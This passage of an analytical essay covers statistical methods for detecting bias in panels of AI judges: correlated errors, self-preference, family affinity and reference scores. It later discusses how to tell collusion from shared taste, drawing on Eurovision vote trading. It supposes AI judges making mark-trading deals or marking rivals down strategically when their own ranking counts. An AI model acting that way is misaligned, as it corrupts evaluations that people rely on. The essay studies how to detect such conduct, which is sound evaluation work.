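In simulations, the benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and the feature grew, and became a loss at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the size of the bias and the number of answers. An analyst can't use this crossing point as a threshold, because measuring the correlation requires knowing the quality of the answers.

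### Two ways to get the missing information

A few trusted labels can show whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues apply it only if the corrected model matches the labels at least as well as the plain one. They tested this rule on 60 pools with five judges, drawing 100 random sets of labels for each pool. With five labels, the rule wrongly allowed a correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more labels it never did, though testing only 60 pools can't rule out failures in up to 6% of pools.

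The rule is cautious, so it also misses many useful corrections. Where the correction would have helped, the rule allowed it 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with forty. With forty labels, the share of best answers found averaged 0.76, compared with 0.85 when the correction was always applied.

Xu and colleagues accept labels from people or from a strong AI judge. The AI judge is a risky source because it may share the preference being studied. Correcting for length lowered agreement with the Nectar ranking, but GPT-4 produced that ranking, so the drop doesn't show that the longer answers were better.

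Labels for one candidate's answers may also be poor evidence of how accurately a judge scores another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges separated right from wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. Using one set of labels to correct the scores of both models can reverse their ranking, as happened in Fiedler's case study.

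The other remedy changes what the judge compares. If the judge sees the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, the two versions have the same merit, which cancels:

logit P(judge picks the elaborate version) = w + π

Showing the pair in both orders then separates w from π. Xu and colleagues wrote pools of answers in both versions and analysed the verdicts twice, first giving each version its own merit and then giving both versions the same merit. The analysis with separate merits again gave 0.0000 nats of information about w. The analysis with shared merit gave 10.8 nats with eight pieces of content and 172.7 with forty. Even 10.8 nats is strong evidence, because it means the data are about 49,000 times as likely under the best value of w as under the worst value tested.

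Pairing works only for features that somebody has thought to vary, and only if varying them doesn't change the quality of the answer. The clauses in the Moon answers were deliberately empty, but an explanation added to a real answer may help the reader, and w would then include a reward that the answer deserves.

### What carries over to affinity

Xu and colleagues name a preference for the judge's own model family as another feature that an analyst could add. Their result applies in full when there is only one judge, so an analyst cannot use one Claude judge's choices to separate its affinity for Claude's answers from the quality of those answers. The same problem arises in estimating GPT-4's affinity from GPT-4's verdicts alone.

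With several judges, part of the result no longer applies. Give each judge its own reward for elaboration, w_j. Adding δx_c to the merits and subtracting δ from every w_j still changes nothing, so the panel's average reward remains unknown. But the difference between two judges' rewards stays the same whatever δ is, so the data can determine it. If rewards of 1.2 for Ash and 0.4 for Elm fit the data, then so do 0.8 and 0, with higher merits for elaborate answers. Either way, Ash rewards elaboration by 0.8 more than Elm does. (This assumes that the two are equally sharp, or that the model estimates their sharpness.)

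Likewise, the data determine only how affinities differ between judges, so double-centring in effect assumes that the panel as a whole is impartial. The ratings can show that Claude judges favour Claude's answers over GPT's more than GPT judges do, but not which judges, if any, are impartial.

Xu's result also poses no problem for a family term f, which applies only when judge and candidate are related, if the panel has judges from different families. Merit is the same for every judge, so it cannot account for a bonus that only some judges give. But f is estimated from the difference between relatives' and outsiders' ratings, so the estimate would be the same whether relatives marked the family up or outsiders marked it down.

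Examiners face a similar limit when a test may be unfair to one group of pupils. If every question is harder for that group by the same amount, the answers look exactly as if the group were less able. According to *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for this problem, an anchor question known to be fair can distinguish the two cases. Comparing two questions requires no anchor, but a difference between them doesn't show which one is unfair, and two equally unfair questions show no difference.

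### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average error of n judges then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent judges would have an average error with variance σ²/n, so the panel is as reliable as a smaller number of independent judges:

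effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If nine judges carry two votes' worth of information, then 9 / (1 + 8r) = 2, which gives r = 3.5/8, or about 0.44.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted any departure from their majority as an error. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.440 and the nine votes were equivalent to 1.99.

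The panel of nine judges got 72.0% of the sentence pairs right, and its best member got 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have got about 94% right. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. On the 319 pairs where the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Ambiguous sentence pairs, which could make good judges err together, explain only part of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that human panels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on similar tasks, although that estimate comes from simulated panels of ten.

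The variance formula also separates the error that more judges can remove from the error they cannot:

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

With nine judges and r = 0.4375, the shared part of the remaining variance is 0.4375σ² and the unshared part is 0.0625σ², so seven-eighths of that variance is shared. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would count as only 1/r, or about 2.3, independent votes.

These figures measure errors on single items, so they don't show how wrong a ranking of models is. All nine judges may wrongly favour Birch on one prompt and Cedar on the next, and such errors average out over thousands of prompts. Shared errors don't average out when they follow a feature, such as formatting, that some candidates have more often than others.

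### What a more diverse panel removes

Replacing copies of one judge with different models helps. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several votes from the same model on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. The votes' errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, well above the 0.39 to 0.44 that Kohli found between different models on other tasks. Combining five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model gave the right answer 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

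In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three different models, with varied prompts and rating scales, had 37.0% less bias on average than single judges when rating sentiment and 34.6% less when rating toxicity, which left nearly two-thirds of the bias in place.

Choosing judges from different developers does not fully remove the remaining correlation between them. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The average correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs within a family than for pairs across families. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93, partly because the most accurate judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

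Mukherjee and colleagues tested how far averaging could go. Five judges from different developers and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The researchers compared the judges with the average rating of two of the people, and used the third person as a benchmark. Their results, converted from angles to correlations, were:

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One person |
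|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Natural language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Invented facts | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

On the task's requirements, which a rater can check, the average of two judges was already closer to the human average than another person's rating was. On the other two criteria, averaging more judges helped a lot, but the improvement levelled off slightly short of one person's agreement with the human average. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would close the gap. For invented facts, that conclusion depends on a difference of 0.01 and an extrapolation from five judges, so there is better evidence that the improvement levels off than that it stops short of one person.

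Diversity among judges is more useful when combined with outside labels. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 judges that shared one bias, and used 100 or 400 human labels to learn how to interpret the panel's ratings. The shared bias raised the error only when the judges were near-copies of one another. In the worst case, with 400 labels, the error was about twice that of a panel of unrelated judges. When the judges varied more around the shared bias, the labels were enough to recover the human view, even if the panel's shared preference was the opposite of the human one.

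## Checking the panel against outside measures of quality

A reference score can separate real quality from a taste the whole panel shares, but only if the score measures quality well. Researchers have used human ratings, stronger AI judges and checkable answers as references, and each has its own errors.

### Human scores in a regression

Spiliopoulou and colleagues put human scores directly into a model of the judges' ratings. In the notation used here, judge j's rating of an answer by candidate c is

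rating = μ + a_j + g_j R + s_j [c is j] + f_j [c is a relative of j] + η_d + error

R is the human score for the same answer on the same criterion. As before, a_j is the judge's leniency, while g_j measures how closely its ratings follow the human scores. Each bracket equals 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. s_j is the extra support a judge gives its own answers, and f_j, which all judges in a family share, is the extra support for answers from related models. The last term, η_d, allows for criteria on which AI judges are generally more generous than people. If g_j is 0.8, s_j is 0.25, and the judge's own answer and another model's answer both have a human score of 0.5, then, leaving out the other terms, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

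Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and each model rated all 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained annotators also rated every answer, and R is the average of their ratings.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed self-preference. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers significantly lower than the human scores predicted. The family preference among Claude and GPT judges also appeared in individual models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both older Claude models. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average ratings fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but large enough to decide a close comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

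A judge may also like some feature of its own answers that people don't care about, and the regression would count this as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for one such feature, length, and the estimates hardly changed.

### What noise in the reference does

The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.28 across the criteria, ranging from 0.14 for logical robustness to 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that such variation can inflate estimates of self-preference. A short derivation gives the size of the inflation (author's own calculation).

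Let the reliability r be the share of the variation in a model's human scores that reflects real differences in quality. Random error in those scores flattens the slope that the regression finds, from g to g × r. Now suppose that a judge's own answers are better than the others by D on average. The judge then rates its own answers higher by gD + s. The errors average out over many answers, so the human scores show the whole gap D, but the flattened slope attributes only grD of the difference to quality. The rest goes into the self term:

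estimated self-preference = s + g(1 − r)D

With a slope of 0.8, a reliability of 0.6 and a gap of 0.5, a judge with no self-preference gets a self-preference estimate of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this error, because it depends on the reliability of each score. If the judge's answers are worse than average, D is negative and so is the error. Noise therefore makes strong models appear to favour themselves and weak models appear to mark themselves down.

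The published results partly fit this pattern, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the stronger models and Llama 3 8B was one of the two weakest. But noise probably doesn't explain all of them. If an alpha of 0.28 is the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.54. With a slope of 0.8, a false self-preference of 0.02 would require a quality gap of about 0.05, which is half the range of most average ratings. Llama 3 8B's negative result was also strongest for faithfulness to the source text, where people saw almost no difference between models, so D should have been close to zero.

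A merit term for each candidate would remove most of the error because all nine models judged the same answers. For the same reason, noise in the human labels was harmless in Awuni and colleagues' fully crossed panel, even though their two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48).

### Stronger judges as the reference

Human scores are expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as a "gold" judgment. Their DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is

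DBG = how often the judge picks its own answer − how often the gold judges pick that answer

For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B on 52.3% of the prompts, while Llama picked the Qwen answers on 50.0%. The gold judges picked the Qwen answers on 54.5%, so Qwen has a DBG score of −2.2 points. Without the gold judges, the gap between the two models' rates would look like mild self-preference by one or the other.

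The DBG score is easiest to interpret when the two models are about equally good. If a fair judge would pick an answer with probability p, a small bias of b logits raises that probability by about b × p(1 − p). A bias of 0.4 logits raises a 50% probability to 60%, but a 92% probability to only 94.5%. Equally biased judges can therefore have very different DBG scores.

The gold judges may also be biased. If they favor the same answers by b′ logits, the DBG score measures b − b′. The score is then a column contrast between the judge and three outside judges, and it doesn't detect any bias they all share. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked the gold judgments against human judgments on 100 comparisons between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model won 66% of the comparisons in the gold judgments and 63% in the human ones, and the two sets of judgments agreed on 74%. With those win rates,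 they would agree on 54% by chance (author's own calculation).

A weak model can get a high DBG score without any self-preference. If it chose between answers at random, it would pick its own 50% of the time, and if the gold judges picked them 10% of the time, its score would be 40 points. When each Qwen2.5 model compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. This difference may therefore not mean that larger models favour themselves less.

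### When preferring one's own answer is correct

Mathematics, factual questions and code offer a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents on all three types of task. They then looked at the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, and calculated two measures:

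- **Legitimate self-preference:** of the times the judge picked its own answer, the share in which that answer was right.
- **Harmful self-preference:** of the times the judge's answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, the share in which the judge picked its own.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference was legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, it did so 73% of the time. Larger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they tended to pick their own answer more often.

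The high legitimate share does not show that the models judge well, because a model can reach it without reading either answer. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 such disagreements and always picks itself. Its self-preference is 90% legitimate, but its harmful rate is 100% because it also picks itself in all 10 cases where it is wrong. A model that always picks itself is also right as a judge whenever it is right as a solver. This accounts for part of the finding that models which solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90.

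The harmful rate has a different weakness. It covers only questions the judge got wrong, and a judge that can't solve a problem may not be able to grade answers to it either. The judge might have accepted the same wrong answer from any model.

### A control for questions the judge can't mark

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They start with a question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, according to an answer key or a group of reference judges, and find a third model whose answer lost to the same opponent's. The judge then compares each losing answer with the winning one. Self-preference is the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer minus the probability that it votes for the third model's.

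| Judge | Task | Vote for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | General instructions | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | General instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
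| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model judged almost at random. It voted for losing answers half the time, whoever had written them, so its DBG score of 41.7 points was not a sign of self-preference. The larger Qwen models had DBG scores near zero but favoured their own losing answers by about ten points. This bias can be missing from a DBG score because the score covers all comparisons, so votes for the judge's own bad answers can cancel out failures to vote for its good ones.

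Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and on average 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. This average matches the unweighted mean of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 published results, excluding four on news summaries (author's own calculation). A judge that votes for its own losing answers less often than for others' counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets the results of judges with a real preference. The remaining 10% is therefore not a typical level of self-preference. Many judges show none, while a few of the larger ones show 20 points or more.

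The control also weakens the finding by Chen, Wei and colleagues that reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. The excess fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, but it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5 14B on MATH500.

The two losing answers may still differ in how bad they are or contain different mistakes, and a judge is more likely to accept a mistake it made itself. When Roytburg and colleagues used only third-party answers that were wrong in the same way as the judge's, the results were similar but less precise, so a judge's tendency to accept its own mistakes doesn't seem to explain the remaining preference.

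The large negative results for GPT-4 are less trustworthy. Its control summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B. These models are all newer than GPT-4 and may have written better summaries even when they lost. The results therefore don't overturn the evidence of self-preference in the mutual ratings that Panickssery and colleagues collected.

### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach compares only answers that an outside measure rates as equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 models to 100 prompts, from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each judge then compared its own answer with an equal one in both orders, and they counted how often it picked its own both times. As a baseline,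 they subtracted how often the judge picked a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answers in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Self-preference differed significantly from zero in 17 of the 20 models and was positive for eight and negative for nine. However, seven of the 20 failed a basic test that required picking the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time.

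Yang, Hu and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences for style and length, but it can't do so reliably. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and always writes the longest answer itself, would pick its own answer every time. In the baseline pairs, the designated answer is the longer one about half the time, so the judge would pick it about half the time. The method would therefore give a self-preference of about 50 points, though the judge chooses only by length. The baseline does correct for judges whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers.

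Noise also affects the matching. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.658, which suggests that their average has a reliability (r) of about 0.79. As in the regression, matching on a noisy score leaves 1 − r of the real gap between the models, here about a fifth (author's own calculation). If one model's answers are a full point better on average, they are still about 0.2 points better in the "equal" pairs. Three human experts who grouped 1,000 answers by quality agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs, though the sample was deliberately weighted towards close cases.

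### Which explanations each method removes

| Method | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | Leniency, and quality that people score reliably | Quality that people miss or score inconsistently |
| Stronger judges | Quality that the gold judges recognise | Guessing by a weak judge |
| Checkable answers | A correct preference for a correct answer | Inability to mark a hard question |
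| Matched losing answers | Inability to mark a hard question | One losing answer being better than the other |
| Equal-quality pairs | Large differences in quality, and verdicts that follow the order | A taste for a style the judge happens to write in |

For tasks with an answer key, the most convincing evidence of affinity comes from comparing how a judge rates two answers to the same question that contain the same mistake, because the judge's ability to mark the question is the same for both. No comparable test exists for open-ended writing, where every measure of quality depends on someone's judgment.

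None of the five methods shows whether a judge responds to authorship itself or to some feature of its own writing. Chae and colleagues separated the two by using false labels. In their unlabelled experiment, the control for quality came from the same ten judges, so it could not have detected a preference that all ten shared.

### Reference scores as anchors for merit

A latent model can use reference scores without having one for every answer. The panel's ratings determine only the sum of real quality, q_c, and the panel's shared taste, t_c. Suppose that people also score some of candidate c's answers, and their average score is

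R_c = m + ℓq_c + error

where m and ℓ convert the panel's scale into the human one. Raising q_c and lowering t_c by the same amount still leaves the panel's ratings unchanged, but it now changes the predicted human score. The human scores therefore anchor merit. This also avoids the false self-preference that noise causes in a regression, because the model treats R_c as an imperfect measurement of quality instead of as quality itself. To do so it needs to know how large the errors are, which requires more than one annotator for at least some answers.

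The invented panel of Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm shows how much an anchor can change. Their sixteen marks could not show whether Ash and Birch marked each other up or marked the other two down. Suppose people score all four on the same scale, and treat those people as an extra judge with no affinities (author's own calculation):

| Human scores for Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm | Judges that look impartial | Judges that look partial |
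|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 6, 5 | None | All four, equally |
| 5, 6, 7, 6 | Cedar and Elm | Ash and Birch |
| 7, 8, 5, 4 | Ash and Birch | Cedar and Elm |

In the second row, Cedar's marks match the human scores exactly and Elm's are one point lower throughout, so Elm is merely strict. Ash and Birch favour themselves and each other over Cedar and Elm by four points. In the third row the two pairs swap roles, so Cedar and Elm show the favouritism, although the panel's marks are the same in all three cases.

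A small number of labels can settle a question about an effect this large. If a single human score has a random error of about one point, 25 scores per candidate give the difference between two candidates with a standard error of 0.28. Detecting an affinity of 0.4 points would take about 100 scores per candidate, which reduce the standard error to 0.14. With fewer labels, the result depends more on the prior. Suppose the prior for shared taste has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the human average for a candidate has a standard error of 0.2. The model then attributes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04), or 69%, of any disagreement between panel and people to shared taste, and the rest to error in the human scores (author's own calculation). With no labels at all, the estimate again rests on the assumption that the panel is impartial. Xu and colleagues used their trusted labels only to decide whether to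 apply a correction, but anchors also help to estimate its size.

### A reference from the family

An anchor assumes that the reference has no affinity for any candidate. If the reference overrates a candidate by x points, the model raises that candidate's merit by x and lowers every judge's estimated affinity for it by x. Suppose a judge favours its own answers by 0.4 points, and the reference scores come from a related model that also overrates those answers by 0.4. The judge's estimated self-preference is then zero, and unbiased judges appear to underrate its answers by 0.4. The third row of the table above could arise in this way if the scores came from a model related to Ash and Birch instead of from people.

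Published studies have this problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues say they excluded the families of their two reference judges from the test. But one of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, comes from Google, as do two of the models they tested, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, then the answers it rates equal to Gemma's are actually better. The self-preference measured for the two models, 18.1 and 15.2 points, would then be too low. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested a Gemma model and used a Gemini model as one of their gold judges.

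In the news-summary test by Roytburg and colleagues, GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, and the judges were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. If GPT-5 favours related models, it marks a GPT-4 summary as the loser only when that summary is clearly worse than its rival, while a Llama summary can lose by being slightly worse. The GPT-4 summaries in the comparison would then be worse than the controls, which could explain part of the negative result.

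Spiliopoulou and colleagues avoided this when they tested AI ratings as a replacement for human scores. They took the reference scores from one family's judges at a time and removed that family's answers and its other ratings from the analysis, so no reference judge scored a relative. The main results held. But this method protects only against relationships that the analyst knows about. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues measured a DBG score of 4.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with DeepSeek-V3 as one of the gold judges. The tested model began as a Qwen model and was then trained on the outputs of another DeepSeek model, so an analyst who sorted models by the developer of their base model would have treated it as unrelated to DeepSeek-V3.

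## Telling collusion from shared taste

Suppose human scores confirm that Ash and Birch overrate each other's answers. Either collusion or shared taste would put them close together on the map, so a cluster of judges isn't evidence of collusion.

### Taste, favour and deal

If Ash and Birch share a taste, each marks the other up round after round, and they should also agree about everyone else's work. In a deal, Ash marks Birch up because Birch does the same for Ash, and the two need not agree about anyone else. A one-sided favour, such as Turkey's support for Armenia at Eurovision, does not depend on getting anything in return.

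| Cause | Extra marks between Ash and Birch | Their marks for other models | Term in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | Both ways, steady | Similar | Distance, d |
| One-sided favour | One way | No particular pattern | Product, u_i'v_j |
| Deal | Both ways, while the deal lasts | No particular pattern | Correlation within the pair, ρ |

As in Hoff's model of trade, ρ is the correlation between the residuals of a pair's two ratings of each other. Here, the residuals are what remains after removing leniency, merit and closeness.

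In practice the terms overlap. If Ash and Birch exchange favours in every round, a map fitted to those ratings moves them closer together, and ρ captures only the part of the exchange that doesn't fit the map's geometry. A product term can also account for the exchange, since it can be positive in both directions.

An analyst should therefore estimate closeness from data that a deal could not have affected, such as the marks Ash and Birch give to outside models that judge nobody. The two judges have nothing to gain from those models, so similar marks for those models' answers point to shared taste.

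### The same reciprocity, with and without a deal

In the next example, four judges rate one another but not themselves, and an analyst has already removed the effects of leniency and merit from the ratings. Ash and Birch have similar tastes, as do Cedar and Elm. Based on earlier ratings, made before any deal was possible, the analyst expects closeness in taste to add 2 points within these two pairs and subtract 1 point in all the others. Each cell shows the extra points the first model gave the second, then the extra points the second gave the first.

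| Pair | Expected from closeness | No deal: extra marks | No deal: after removing closeness | Deal: extra marks | Deal: after removing closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch | +2 | +2, +2 | 0, 0 | +1.5, +1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Cedar, Elm | +2 | +2, +2 | 0, 0 | +1.5, +1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Ash, Cedar | −1 | 0, −1 | +1, 0 | +1, 0 | +2, +1 |
| Birch, Elm | −1 | 0, −1 | +1, 0 | +1, 0 | +2, +1 |
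| Ash, Elm | −1 | −2, −1 | −1, 0 | −2.5, −1.5 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| Birch, Cedar | −1 | −2, −1 | −1, 0 | −2.5, −1.5 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| Correlation between directions | | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Even without a deal, the marks that two models give each other have a correlation of 0.86. Closeness explains all of this correlation, though it can look like a strong habit of returning favours. The correlation falls to zero once the analyst subtracts the expected values from the marks.

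Now suppose Ash and Cedar, whose tastes differ, agree to add three points to each other's marks. The raw correlation is still 0.86, so the analyst can't detect the change from it. After the analyst subtracts closeness, a correlation of 0.75 remains.

This shows that there is a deal but not which pair made it. Birch and Elm have no deal, yet their leftovers are identical to those of Ash and Cedar. Removing leniency and merit spreads the three points across the table, and with four models, each of these two pairs ends up with one point. With eight models, the pair that made the deal would keep 2.1 points, and each pair of bystanders would have only 0.14 (author's own calculation).

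### Four tests and the data they need

A test for excess reciprocity, as in the example, needs ratings in both directions for every pair, many rounds and a separate estimate of closeness. Even then, reciprocity can arise without collusion. Ash and Birch may mark each other up on a prompt because they gave the same answer. Comparing Ash's marks for Birch on half the prompts with Birch's marks for Ash on the other half removes this effect. Another cause is rivalry, since two close rivals who independently mark each other down also produce a positive correlation.

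Judging the same answers with and without names tests whether judges need to know whose work they are marking. Hiding the names should remove support that comes from a deal based on names, but not support that comes from shared taste. If two models support each other more when names are shown, a deal becomes more plausible, although each may just like the other's reputation. If nothing changes, partners could still be recognising each other's wording, which an analyst could test by paraphrasing the answers. In the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues, showing the names slightly reduced self-preference.

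Another test is to tell judges, at random, either that their marks will affect their own ranking or that they won't, and have them mark the same answers in both conditions. If the marks reflect only taste, they should not change. A judge that marks its rivals down when the ranking counts is acting strategically, but it can do that without colluding. If two judges were colluding, each would give the other higher marks when the ranking counts.

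Finally, an analyst can check whether judges return earlier favours. This requires several rounds and a term for how much more than expected j gave i in the previous round. Steady affinity can look like returned favours, because two judges that like each other's work will probably rate each other highly in every round. The analyst can rule this out by showing Ash a randomly altered record of the marks Birch gave it earlier. A language model with fixed weights has no access to earlier rounds unless its prompt or a file contains them, so removing the record should stop it from returning favours.

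### Vote trading at Eurovision

In the Eurovision Song Contest, Cyprus gives Greece an average of 7.41 points more than Greece usually receives, and Greece gives Cyprus 6.26 more than Cyprus usually receives, according to a VoxEU article. In *The Eurovision Song Contest. Is voting political or cultural?*, Ginsburgh and Noury (2008) tested whether vote trading explains such exchanges in the contests from 1975 to 2003. They predicted the points one country gives another from the quality of the song, the points the other country gave it in the previous contest, and differences in language and culture. To measure quality, they averaged the points from other countries, leaving out known members of the performer's voting bloc.

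In an analysis of 4,074 votes, each point received in the previous contest was associated with 0.026 more points in return (standard error 0.013) without controls for language and culture. Adding those controls to the analysis of the same votes reduced the estimate to 0.014, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Reciprocity within the same contest also fell, from 0.082 to 0.026, when Ginsburgh and Noury controlled for language and culture. They estimated it on 100 random halves of the data, and it was significant in all 100 without these controls but in only 10 with them. This comparison is less reliable because missing cultural data reduced the sample from 6,452 votes to 2,509. Adding language alone barely changed the estimate, so most of the fall came when they added the cultural measures.

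Ginsburgh and Noury conclude that apparent vote trading is sincere voting for good songs and for culturally similar countries. But their test averages over all pairs, so it could miss a few real deals. If one pair in fifty returned every point and nobody else returned any, the average would be about 0.02 points returned per point received (author's own calculation).

Clerides and Stengos (2012), in *Love thy Neighbour, Love thy Kin*, reached a similar conclusion from the 25 contests between 1981 and 2005. They found strong evidence of clusters of countries that exchange votes regardless of song quality, and some evidence of reciprocity, but no evidence of strategic voting.

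Other researchers use the word "collusion" more loosely. Mantzaris and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Collusion and Voting Biases Between Countries During the Eurovision Song Contest*, simulated contests in which every country hands out its points at random. They counted a country as biased toward another if its average points for that country over several years exceeded 95% of the simulated averages, and called the pair collusive if the bias ran both ways. By this test, Greece and Cyprus colluded, as did several Nordic countries. Germany's bias toward Turkey was one-way, which the researchers suggest may reflect migration.

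Random voting is a poor baseline because good songs attract votes from everyone. Suppose ten countries regularly send strong songs, and each has an even chance of passing the threshold with any given voter. About 11 of the 45 pairs among them would then count as collusive, even with no deal or affinity between them (author's own calculation). The test also doesn't account for shared taste. Its results, including the one-way links, are useful for describing who supports whom, but they don't show collusion in the sense of an understanding between countries.

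Strategic voting does appear in more recent contests. Battiston, Magnani and colleagues (2025) found in *Country Music* that in the finals both juries and the public tended to give fewer points to close competitors of their own country's entry. They compared each vote with the song's average and controlled for how the two countries had voted in the past. They identified close competitors by rankings within the contest and by betting odds, fan polls and Spotify popularity. The outside measures matter because a song's ranking in the final depends partly on the votes under study.

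A country can mark down a rival without any agreement, so these results are evidence of strategic voting but not of deals between countries. Battiston and colleagues also found that the semi-finals make strategic voting easier by revealing which songs are strong. The contest has held two semi-finals only since 2008, which may help explain why Clerides and Stengos found no strategic voting in earlier years.

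### Six juries in 2022

The best evidence of a deal comes from Eurovision's second semi-final in 2022. The news site wiwibloggs (2022) published the full statement by the contest's organiser, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), about the juries of Azerbaijan, Georgia, Montenegro, Poland, Romania and San Marino. Four of these juries ranked the other five countries as their top five. Another had all five in its top six, and the last had four in its top four and the fifth in its top seven. The 15 other juries ranked five of the six countries outside the top eight, including four in the bottom six. The EBU replaced the six juries' votes with calculated results.

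Each of these juries had 17 songs to rank, so a random ranking would put the other five countries in the top five places about once in 6,188 tries (author's calculation). The main alternative to collusion is shared taste, which would require six countries to like the same unpopular kind of music, to have all entered it that year, and to like almost none of the other twelve songs as much. That is hard to believe, but the statement cites the voting pattern as evidence and describes no communication between the juries.

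One commenter on wiwibloggs objected that Australia and Sweden had also given each other 12 points. Sweden finished first in that semi-final and Australia second, so merit could explain much of their exchange. The six juries stand out because they supported songs that the other juries ranked low.

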